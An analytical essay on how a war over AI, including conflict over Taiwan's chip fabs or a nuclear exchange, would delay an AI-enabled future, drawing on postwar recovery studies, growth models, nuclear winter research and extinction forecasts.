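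*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), the study behind their article, tested the idea against past international crises. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to appear together with an outcome, in this case escalation. On the whole, supply chains spread over many countries had a pacifying effect. This is some evidence for their view, but it can't show that chips would prevent a war over Taiwan. Few past crises involved anything like ASML's monopoly. The causation may also run the other way, since companies avoid spreading production across borders where they expect a war.

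Even if chokepoints deter war, American policy may be weakening that deterrent. The United States and its allies already refuse to sell China EUV machines and restrict its access to the best AI chips, so China has less access left to lose. Pham and Scholten draw on the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose it, they may decide to fight. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

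Pham and Scholten therefore want narrower export controls, with clear conditions for lifting them. They also support TSMC's fabs in Arizona but oppose moving the whole supply chain to the United States, which might be less willing to defend Taiwan if it no longer needed the island's chips. They concede that their advice assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects an invasion soon might reasonably prefer to keep China's technology behind for now and build more fabs in Arizona.

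AI could even make the fabs' destruction attractive to China. China would lose more of its yearly output than the United States, 11% compared with 6.6%. But far more of the world's AI compute goes to the United States than to China, and some of China's chips come from its own fabs, so losing Taiwan would slow American AI much more. If Chinese leaders feared American superintelligence as much as MAIM assumes, they might welcome a three-year delay. The AI-enabled future would then add to the danger of war, because China would have more reason to interrupt it if the United States alone stood to gain more from it.

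Chinese leaders might also accept an economic loss if they expected it to be temporary. An 11% fall in one year's output equals about 40 days of production. China could eventually recover from that, but Taiwan's permanent separation would be a failure for the ruling party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification. Bloomberg Economics thinks that a move by Taiwan towards formal independence could lead China to invade despite the risks.

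A failed invasion would also be a catastrophe for the party, and fear of failure probably restrains Beijing more than anything that might happen to TSMC. Defense Priorities similarly judged the chips to be a weak reason for China to invade and weak protection for Taiwan.

### Capital, delay and what could make the loss permanent

TSMC invested $40.9 billion in 2025. If replacing its plants in Taiwan cost ten times that much, the bill would be about $400 billion, less than a twentieth of the output the world would lose in the first year. The table compares these losses with the cost of delay, using the earlier value of $1,000 trillion for the AI-enabled future.

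| Loss, in trillions of dollars | War, three-year delay, ρ = 1% | War, three-year delay, ρ = 0.1% | Blockade, one-year delay, ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| First year's output | 10.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| Delay | 29.6 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 40.6 | 14.0 | 15.9 |

If waiting causes a loss of 1% a year, delay makes up nearly three-quarters of the loss from the war, but at 0.1% a year, lost output makes up about three-quarters. The factories themselves are a small part of either total. The table leaves out the people killed, the damage to the rest of Taiwan and any output lost after the first year, so the true loss would be higher.

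None of the losses in the table is permanent. ASML, Samsung and Intel could still exist after every fab in Taiwan was destroyed, and between them they know how to build more. The losses would become permanent only if the war spread until no country could support a chip industry and none ever recovered, or if it left one government in lasting control of advanced AI and unwilling to share the benefits. Bloomberg Economics leaves nuclear weapons out of its model but warns that a war between the United States and China would carry a significant risk of escalation. If that risk included a 1% chance of losing the AI-enabled future for good, that chance would add $9.7 trillion in expected losses, nearly as much as the output lost in the war's first year.

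## Germany and Japan after the Second World War

In the last months of the Second World War, American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed 2.2 million buildings, almost half of those standing there. Within a generation Japan was one of the richest countries in the world, and West Germany had recovered in much the same way. If countries usually recover like this, destroying capital sets an economy back for some years without lowering its long-run growth path. Even a very destructive war over AI might then do little lasting harm to the future AI could bring.

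### What happened to the bombed cities

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. The bombing left about 80% of them, including Kyoto, almost untouched, so they could compare these cities with the rest. A city might have shrunk during the war for other reasons, so they used only the part of the population change that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. On that measure, the typical city had regained its old share of the population by 1960. After they allowed for how fast each city had been growing before the war, the recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965.

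Most of the people missing from these cities in 1947 were refugees, who may have gone home later. Returning refugees are a weaker explanation for the recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The atomic bombs killed about 21% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, and many Japanese were afraid of radiation. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, Hiroshima somewhat more slowly. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* uses data on individual city blocks to show that Hiroshima's ruined center was the main hub of business again within five years. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004), a study of 114 Japanese cities, found that a bombed city typically recovered even the particular industries it had before.

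Government reconstruction spending seems to have had little effect on which cities recovered. Between 1947 and 1960, Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by 55% to 96%, and Davis and Weinstein attribute less than one percentage point of that to reconstruction spending. But they count only money meant for particular places, and nationwide food aid and industrial subsidies could have helped every city.

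Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) repeated the exercise for Germany in *The strategic bombing of German cities during World War II*. They found that bombing had a large but temporary effect on the growth of cities in the west. They did not find the same recovery in the east, and they think the most likely reason is the difference in economic systems. Millions of East Germans also left for the west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, which probably held back the growth of eastern cities too.

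Vietnam was much poorer than Germany or Japan, but it also seems to have recovered from very heavy bombing. *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2006) compared 584 districts, using each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between north and south, to separate the effect of the bombs from other differences between districts. It found no robust harm to consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002, and no robust increase in poverty. Miguel and Roland later discovered that they had converted the districts' map coordinates wrongly, a serious error in a study that relies on distance, and published corrected results in *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"*. Neighboring Laos did worse. *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia, 2021) describes a devastating legacy from the bombing of 1964 to 1975. Unexploded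 bombs in Laos's fields still make the land dangerous to farm or build on.

All these comparisons are between places in the same country, so they can't show whether the country as a whole became poorer. If the war had made every Japanese city permanently 20% poorer, each could still have regained its old share of the population. *The Costs of Major Wars* (Organski and Kugler, 1977) covers whole countries, using 32 cases. Winners and neutral countries ended up about as powerful as they would have been anyway. Losers fell behind at first, but the effects of defeat faded within 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this the phoenix factor.

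### Why lost machines come back

The standard explanation is a model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Output Y depends on capital K, labor L and technology A:

Y = K^α × (AL)^(1 − α)

Here α is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital. It is roughly one-third in many countries. If a war destroys half the capital and nothing else, output falls to 0.5^(1/3), or 79%, of what it was. The loss is much less than half because the workers are still there and can run the surviving machines for longer hours.

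Suppose a country with capital of 300 produces 100 a year and invests 24. Each year, 5% of the capital wears out, so 15 of the 24 replaces what wears out. The other 9 adds 3% to the capital stock, just enough to keep up with population growth of 1% and technical progress of 2%. A war then halves its capital to 150 and cuts its output to 79. The country still invests 24% of its output, now 19, but only 7.5 of capital wears out each year. The remaining 11.5 makes the capital stock grow by 7.7% a year instead of 3%. Investors have good reason to keep building, because each surviving machine now produces 59% more than before the war.

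As the country rebuilds, this advantage shrinks. Close to its old path, the remaining gap closes at a yearly rate of

(1 − α) × (population growth + technical progress + depreciation) = 2/3 × 8% = 5.3%

At that rate, half the gap closes in about 13 years (ln 2 / 0.053), and half of what remains closes in the next 13. The path itself depends on people's saving, population, skills and knowledge, not on how much capital survived the war.

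Germany and Japan recovered faster than the example implies. By 1956, Japan's government had declared the postwar period over. Both countries invested heavily and could copy methods that American companies had already developed, and the example includes neither factor. In West Germany, bombing had also destroyed less industrial capacity than the damage to cities suggested. Vonyó (2012), in *The bombing of Germany*, found that factories were partly idle because they lacked workers, and that the economy stayed badly disrupted until cities had rebuilt their housing.

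### Wars with slower recoveries

Economists may be too optimistic about the cost of war because they have studied Germany and Japan so much. *Discussion of "The Price of War"* (Monteiro, 2025) notes that most of what economists know about this cost comes from the Second World War, or from Britain and the United States.

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses economic data for 60 countries going back to 1870. When a country becomes a battlefield and the casualties equal 2% of its population, its output is nearly 10% below the prewar trend after four years. Output is still about 5% below the trend after eight years, and the recovery takes about 12. Countries that win also suffer this loss if the fighting is on their own soil. Countries that fight only abroad lose no output on average, probably because military spending makes up for lost trade.

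Other studies find no full recovery within a decade. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, covered 135 conflicts over the past 75 years and found that output fell by 12% on average and stayed down. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), writing for the International Monetary Fund, studied conflicts since 1945. Output fell by 3% when fighting broke out and by 7% within five years, and some of the loss remained after ten years.

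A decade is too short to tell a permanent loss from a 12-year recovery. But the studies still disagree, since Federle and colleagues find that the average country has recovered about half its loss after eight years. They may disagree partly because they cover different wars. Most conflicts since 1945 have been civil wars, and in about 40% of cases fighting resumed within five years of stopping. Even countries that stayed at peace recovered only a little more than half of the 7% loss, according to Roach's calculation from IMF figures in *The Economics of War*.

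Lost capital explains little of the lost output in the average war. Federle and colleagues find that the capital stock in the war zone falls by a little over 4%. In the Solow model, that would cut output by about 1.5%, but output actually falls by 10%. The comparison is rough, because they have capital figures for only 40 cases and output figures for 206. Much of the remaining loss comes from lower productivity, meaning that the country produces less with the workers and machines it still has. Courts also become less independent, and elections less fair.

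Investment often falls short of the recovery that Solow's model predicts. Benmelech and Monteiro find that credit becomes scarce and investment collapses. In the recoveries that Balima and colleagues studied, people went back to work but the capital stock barely grew. Investors seem to stay away when they expect more fighting, even if new machines could earn high returns.

### Losing scientists and losing laboratories

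German science lost both people and buildings within a few years. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities, and during the war Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many people but few buildings, while others lost buildings but kept their staff.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these differences to compare the loss of scientists with the loss of facilities. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its facilities reduced it by 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ from one another.) The damage from bombing was temporary, but the damage from losing scientists persisted. Losing a department's star scientists was especially harmful.

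The world lost less science from the dismissals than Germany did, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain and the United States. The same would be true of chip engineers who escaped from Taiwan.

Losing data centers would probably slow AI research more than losing laboratories slowed German science, because AI research depends more on equipment. A mathematician in 1935 needed a desk and a library, but an AI researcher today may need thousands of chips to test one idea. However, companies can order more chips as long as somebody is making them, while replacing an experienced researcher takes many years of training.

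War can also harm people who start work long after it ends. Bombing destroyed about a fifth of Germany's housing. According to *The Long-Run Effects of Warfare and Destruction*, the bombing also left Germans who were of school age during the war with 0.3 fewer years of schooling.

### When machines do nearly all the work

In Solow's model, a country recovers from a war that destroys its machines because its workers survive. If AI and robots did nearly all the work, destroying the machines would also destroy most of the workforce, so the country could not recover this way.

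As the capital share rose, losing capital would gradually do more damage to output, and recovery would take longer. At a share of two-thirds, losing half the capital would cut output by 37%, compared with 21% at a share of one-third. If the other numbers stayed the same, closing half the gap would take about 26 years instead of 13.

In the extreme case, output is proportional to capital. If a war destroys half of a country's machines, the rest produce half as much and can build only half as many new ones. The economy grows at the same percentage rate as before, so unless outside investment closes the gap, output stays at half of what it would have been without the war. Investors have no special reason to put their money there, because a machine earns no more in the damaged country than anywhere else.

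Because the economy keeps growing, it still reaches every level of output it would have reached without the war, but later. It has to double once to get back to where it was, which takes ln 2 divided by the growth rate, or 2.3 years at 30% a year, compounding continuously. The table compares this with the Solow economy, whose total output grows by 3% a year.

| Years after the loss of half the capital | Solow economy: shortfall in output | Solow economy: years behind | Machine economy: shortfall in output | Machine economy: years behind |
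|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 7.7 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 13 | 10% | 3.4 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 4% | 1.3 | 50% | 2.3 |

The machine economy loses far more output, but it grows so fast that it is soon only 2.3 years behind where it would have been. Losing 90% of its capital would delay it by only 7.7 years, and losing 99% by about 15. If the future is worth $1,000 trillion and each year of delay costs 1% of that, the 2.3-year delay costs about $23 trillion, which is a large loss but delays that future and does not prevent it.

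The result depends on the growth rate surviving the war. If the attackers destroyed the only factories that could make a vital part, the remaining machines could not multiply at 30% a year until somebody rebuilt those factories. No country has ever sustained growth of 30% a year, and Japan, at its fastest, managed around 10%.

Today's economy is much closer to Solow's model. People still build the data centers and run the chip factories, and they pay for them mostly with income from other work. But compute already grows like the machine economy in one respect. A country that lost nine-tenths of both its chips and its chip production would stay about 29 months behind instead of gradually catching up, as in the earlier example of a campaign against a superpower.

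Unlike a human worker's skills, an AI worker's skills can also survive its destruction. As long as copies of the model weights remain, new chips could put those skills back to work the day they were switched on, whereas a child takes about twenty years to become an engineer.

### What Germany and Japan still had

Both countries lost millions of people but kept most of their engineers, managers and skilled workers. Strikes on data centers would leave nearly all such people alive. A war over Taiwan could kill or trap many of the few thousand people who know how to run the most advanced chip processes, and a nuclear war could kill skilled people in every field at once.

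Of the conditions that helped Germany and Japan recover, peace may be the one that a war over AI is most likely to remove. Both countries surrendered and were occupied, and nobody bombed the factories they rebuilt. A country whose rival was determined to keep it from building superintelligence could not count on the same peace. Suppose the rival destroyed a tenth of its capital every year. In the Solow economy, this would act like a rise in depreciation from 5% to 15%, and output would eventually settle at two-thirds of its normal path for as long as the attacks continued. In the machine economy, growth would fall from 30% to 20%, and the country would fall another four months behind each year. After 30 years it would be ten years behind, whereas a single attack that destroyed half its capital would leave it permanently 2.3 years behind.

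Help from abroad mattered too, though historians disagree about how much. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, and in 1953 West Germany's creditors cut its foreign debts roughly in half. Japan earned dollars by supplying American forces in the Korean War. Balima and colleagues find that successful recoveries usually involve early debt relief as well as aid. The United States was generous partly because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. At first, the Allies had tried to limit German industry so that the country could not rearm. The winner of a war over AI might keep such limits in place, fearing that a rebuilt rival would start the race again.

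The money was useful because the American mainland had come through the war almost untouched and could supply the machinery, fuel and food that Europe and Japan lacked. American companies also licensed their technology to both. If the United States and China wrecked each other's industry, no undamaged economy would be large enough to supply both of them with what they needed to rebuild. Europe, India and the Gulf states could supply a good deal, but not the most advanced chips if the fighting had also destroyed the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

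War in one country also harms its trading partners. Federle and colleagues estimate that a country whose imports from the war zone equal 3% of its output loses about 2% of that output. Countries with no such trade and no shared border lose almost nothing. Few countries would be in that group in a war between the United States and China, because so many buy goods from both.

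## A nuclear war

The United States helped West Germany and Japan rebuild after the Second World War, but a large nuclear war might leave no undamaged economy to provide such help. Bombs could wreck the industry of every leading power within days, and smoke from burning cities could cause hunger in countries that took no part in the fighting.

The war could end in any of four ways, whether it began over Taiwan, through a false alarm or with an attack on data centers.

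| Outcome | What is left | The AI-enabled future |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy loss | Millions or even billions die, but industry keeps running in some countries | Delayed |
| Collapse and recovery | Industry and government break down over most of the world, and the survivors or their descendants rebuild them | Delayed, perhaps by centuries |
| Collapse without recovery | People survive but never regain an advanced industrial society | Lost |
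| Extinction | Nobody | Lost |

Only extinction and collapse without recovery are permanent losses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a society can stay in ruins for centuries and still recover. Most research on nuclear war covers only the first ten or fifteen years, which is too short a period to show whether the survivors would eventually rebuild.

### How burning cities could cool the climate

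A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can start fires several kilometers away. The blast wave that follows puts out some of them and starts others among the wreckage. If there is enough to burn and the wind is light, the separate fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends a column of hot smoke high into the sky. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945, but Nagasaki did not.

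The effect on the climate depends on how high the smoke gets. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 12 kilometers up, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which lifts the soot higher. Winds then spread it around the world. With less sunlight reaching the ground, the land cools within weeks and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the smoke and the gases from the explosions would also damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

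Part of this process has already happened in forest fires. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the Australian fires of 2019 sent about 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere. But only 2.5% of that smoke, about 22,000 tonnes, was black soot, and studies of nuclear war start at 5 million tonnes of soot.

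The most soot that researchers usually consider is 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, compared simulations of such a war in two climate models, and the world's average temperature fell by more than 8°C in both. The last ice age was about 5°C colder than today. Cooling severe enough to ruin harvests over much of the world has been called nuclear winter since the 1980s.

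### Two billion dead, or five billion

The best-known estimates of the famine come from Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 used the weather from six simulated wars to work out how much food each country could still produce. They modeled maize, rice, soybeans, spring wheat and sea fishing, and assumed that other crops would suffer as much as those four. They also assumed that all stored food would be gone after a year and that countries would stop trading food. The table gives four of the six wars. (The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.)

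| War | Weapons | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

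These figures are for a world of 6.7 billion people, because the food data are from 2010. Three to four years after the largest war, crops yield about 90% fewer calories. The United States, Russia and China lose nearly all their food production. Australia does much better because its wheat can still grow, though it could expect many refugees.

In the smallest war, the end of trade does more harm than the cold, which cuts the calories from crops by only 7%. By the same method, about 5% of the world's people, or 350 million, would go without food if countries stopped trading it in a normal year. That is more than the 255 million in the table because after the war people also eat half of the grain they would normally feed to animals.

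With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops that now go to livestock, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. With 150 million tonnes, even equal sharing would leave most people starving unless they found other kinds of food.

Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, describes more hopeful research, which suggests that countries might prevent most of the famine deaths, and possibly all, if trade continues and they adapt quickly. Farmers could move hardy crops towards the equator, and people could grow seaweed or raise edible microbes in tanks. Jehn wrote with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which develops such ideas, but he acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to keep trade going after a nuclear war. In the rice crisis of 2007–08, a much smaller shock led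 one exporter after another to restrict sales.

Xia and colleagues also leave out some things that would make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertilizer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer, far fewer than the famine would cause.

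### The dispute over soot

Researchers broadly agree that 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether a war could put that much there.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues simulated the smallest of the India–Pakistan wars, starting with the fireballs. They work at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Their fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometers, and none of their simulations led to a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at about 9 to 13 kilometers, the climate cooled about as much as in earlier studies, so the studies disagree mainly about how the fires behave.

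Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Owen Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues did most of the earlier studies. They objected that Reisner's team had simulated a city with too little fuel and too much wind, and had stopped the simulation too soon. The simulation also ignored the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses in a rising plume, which can carry smoke higher.

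Reisner's team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). They ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel, and said that the simulated wind was light enough for a firestorm and that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises early. They agreed that the effect of condensation needed more research and that their fire had not become a firestorm, but they thought a firestorm unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. Even if they are right about those cities, a firestorm may not be unlikely in American suburbs full of wooden houses. Jehn adds that outsiders can't easily get the team's data and code to check the results.

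Other groups have since reached results in between. Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, found that the effects of an India–Pakistan war would last about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work. Cheung and colleagues simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia, using a Canadian climate model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before. More than two-thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies. In years 6 to 15, the world was about 0.6°C colder with 24 million tonnes of soot and 0.2°C colder with 12 million. With 12 million tonnes, the first summer was warmer than normal.

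If that is right, Xia and colleagues' estimates for the middle-sized wars are much too high. But the Canadian model represents the stratosphere only coarsely, and it became unstable with more than about 40 million tonnes of soot, so it can't be used to check their estimate for the largest war.

Each side has reasons to doubt the other's motives. Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly played it down. A nuclear winter would make striking first suicidal, so institutions that benefit from a strong first-strike force have a motive to downplay it. Some forecasters have pointed out that many nuclear winter researchers campaign for arms control. Neither suspicion helps much to establish how well a modern city burns, and Jehn says that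 published views on this still range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "guaranteed".

Congress requested the National Academies report as an independent review. The committee did no modeling and did not consider radioactive fallout. It concluded that too much was unknown, especially about fires and how people would respond, to predict the results of any particular war. It also thought that many past studies had assumed too many weapons. It expected that a country would probably use around half of its arsenal, and the report's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia and colleagues' largest war. The committee recommended that several groups run the same wars through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

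The United Nations is also conducting a study, its first on the subject since 1988. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a panel of scientists will report to the General Assembly in 2027. It has not yet published any findings. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a summary of a June meeting, emphasizes how easily damage could spread through global supply chains, including to countries far from the fighting.

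### Would anyone survive?

If the largest war that Xia and colleagues consider went as they describe, about a billion of the world's 6.7 billion people would be alive after two years. The death toll would be horrifying, but humanity would be far from extinct.

80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* says Rodriguez may have spent more time than anyone else studying what would happen after a catastrophe. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Rodriguez considers three disasters. The first kills half of humanity but leaves infrastructure and the climate intact. The second kills 90%, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter. The third combines a worse winter with biological weapons and kills 99.99%, leaving 800,000 people. She thinks extinction within about a generation is "exceedingly unlikely"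 in the first case, "very unlikely" in the second and "fairly unlikely" in the third. She thinks it becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to between 8,000 and 80,000.

Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose that 8 million people are left, in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

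0.99^800 = 0.03%

or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group still had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 45%. But it is hard to believe that a group that large would almost certainly fail everywhere.

A nuclear winter would affect all the groups at once, so their fates would not be fully independent. But it would affect them unequally, because the Southern Hemisphere has fewer targets and more ocean to keep it warm. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* works out which hardy crops New Zealand would need to feed its people if all its trade stopped. Survivors would also have what Rodriguez calls a grace period, when they could live on leftover food and supplies while learning to farm or fish. She estimates that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already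 know how to grow their own food.

Rodriguez presents all this as a first step. She spent five to ten hours on the part about surviving without modern food, water and power, and she leaves out the chance of a second disaster. But *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, also describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for the probabilities of a nuclear catastrophe and of human extinction caused by nuclear weapons. It also surveyed the public. It defined a nuclear catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely each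 group thinks a nuclear catastrophe would be to lead to extinction.

| Group | Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | Extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 7.2% | 0.7% | 10% |
| Public | 10% | 2% | 20% |

Only 13 nuclear experts answered these questions. The groups disagree much more about extinction than about catastrophe, and the institute suggests this reflects different views of nuclear winter. It also lists earlier estimates of the risk over roughly a century. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a 1% chance that nuclear wars would cause extinction by 2100, and Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of an "infinite impact" at 0.005%.

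Ord's 0.1% estimate covers any existential catastrophe, including a collapse without recovery. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 4% to 8%, as the forecasters think, Ord's estimate implies that roughly 1% to 3% of such catastrophes would be permanent. Separate estimates of failed recovery are hard to find. Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, considers both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse unlikely. He said so in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, which summarizes a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill.

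### What survivors would need to rebuild

MacAskill and Ord both expect that civilization would probably recover. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and cities and states followed in many of them. Ord takes this as a sign that the development of civilization does not depend on a lucky accident. Survivors would have better crops and animals than the first farmers had, and they would know that electricity, vaccines and engines are possible. They could take steel and copper from ruined cities instead of mining and smelting ore.

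Much knowledge would survive in books, but a book on metallurgy is of limited use to someone who has never worked a furnace. In *The Knowledge*, the scientist Lewis Dartnell tries to set out the minimum people would need to know to rebuild industry. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models civilizations that repeatedly collapse and recover, argues that such collections of knowledge and the million seed samples in the Svalbard vault in the Norwegian Arctic could speed up rebuilding.

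A small open-weight model on a laptop with a solar panel could also help survivors by answering questions about crop diseases or water treatment for as long as the laptop worked. It would sometimes be wrong, and people with no other source might not find out until a crop failed.

Energy is a more serious worry. The Industrial Revolution ran on coal, and people have already dug up much of the coal that was easiest to reach. MacAskill considers this one of the main threats to recovery, and a reason to leave some coal in the ground now. But proven reserves are still around a trillion tonnes. Britain burned perhaps 15 million tonnes a year around 1800, and at that rate 1% of the reserves would last more than 600 years.

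But much of the remaining coal is too deep to mine by hand, and what lies near the surface may be far from where the survivors live. They could start with charcoal, which Brazil still uses to make some of its iron, and water wheels, which powered many early factories. Oil would be a harder problem, since most new wells require advanced equipment. A slower industrial revolution is therefore more likely than none, although no country has ever industrialized without fossil fuels.

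Survivors of a nuclear war would have to secure food first. According to *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which studies diets after a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, what people could eat would depend heavily on how much industry, energy and trade survived. Seaweed farming requires rope and boats, and growing microbes for food requires a working factory. A country that still had these might avoid collapse. If it had already collapsed, its people would mostly have to rely on fishing, hardy crops and stored food until the sunlight returned.

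The survivors might then face another catastrophe while they were still weak. *Homo sapiens* has lasted for at least 200,000 years, so natural disasters alone are very unlikely to kill all the survivors within a few centuries. Another war or a disease made in a laboratory would be more dangerous. Leftover nuclear weapons would become less of a threat with time, because most modern designs need fresh tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half every 12 years.

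If rebuilding takes 300 years, a 0.01% yearly chance of a disaster that ends the recovery for good adds up to a 3% chance overall, and a 0.1% yearly chance adds up to 26%. There is no good evidence for either yearly figure. Some writers worry about a series of collapses, in which each failed attempt to rebuild leaves less accessible coal for the next. A society could then survive for thousands of years without ever advancing far enough to build a computer.

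### Chip-making after the war

Nobody appears to have published a study of what nuclear war would do to chip-making. The effect would depend largely on which countries fought. Neither India nor Pakistan makes many chips, so if little soot reached the upper atmosphere, a war between them might delay AI by only months, through its effects on trade and financial markets.

With more soot, hunger could shut down even undamaged chip factories. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan import most of their food. Xia and colleagues estimate that with 16 million tonnes of soot, the United States could keep its food supply almost unchanged if people ate half of the grain that now goes to animals. With 47 million tonnes, it would lose nearly 80% of its calories even if people ate that grain. A government facing such a shortage would need electricity and skilled workers more urgently for other things than for making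 AI chips.

A war between the United States and Russia or China would probably hit the industry directly, even if nobody aimed at it. ASML builds its lithography machines in Veldhoven, about 35 kilometers from a Dutch air base where the United States is widely believed to keep nuclear bombs. The machines' lasers come from a factory just outside Stuttgart, where American forces in Europe have their headquarters. ASML also has a large site working on the light source in San Diego, which is home to one of the American navy's main bases. Losing any of these places could stop production of the most advanced machines for years.

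The countries most likely to escape the bombs have little of the chip industry. Singapore makes around a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older kinds, and Malaysia packages and tests many. But Singapore imports more than 90% of its food, and both countries depend on foreign machines. Australia, Brazil and Argentina are better placed to feed themselves, but they would have to build a chip industry almost from nothing.

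The survivors might not be able to afford investment on TSMC's scale, which makes sense only because the company can sell chips to billions of people. A billion survivors, most of them much poorer than before, would buy far fewer. Starting with older designs would be easier. But if chips become twice as efficient every two and a half years, a chip that is 20 years out of date needs 256 times as much electricity for the same work. Such chips would be good enough to run a power grid or a hospital, but far too inefficient to train a model like today's best.

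Experts would be even harder to replace than machines. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear weapons, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the method took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, even though the country was rich and at peace. After a nuclear war, the few surviving specialists in lithography or chip design might spend their remaining years growing food. If no fab opened within about 40 years, most of them would be dead or too old to teach anyone.

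Model weights could outlast the people who made them. Hard drives may fail after a decade or two without maintenance, but film can last for centuries. In 2020, the software company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of computer code on 186 reels of film in an Arctic mine. At the same density, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about 25 reels. Anyone who found them would still need many good chips and instructions for running the model, but would not have to rediscover how to train one.

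### Decades or centuries

It took about 180 years to get from James Watt's improved steam engine to the transistor, and another 72 to get to the first commercial chips made with EUV machines. Survivors who had to start again with steam would know what to aim for and could avoid many dead ends, but they would be fewer and poorer, with worse fuel. If civilization collapses and recovers, a delay of one to three centuries seems plausible, though it could be much longer.

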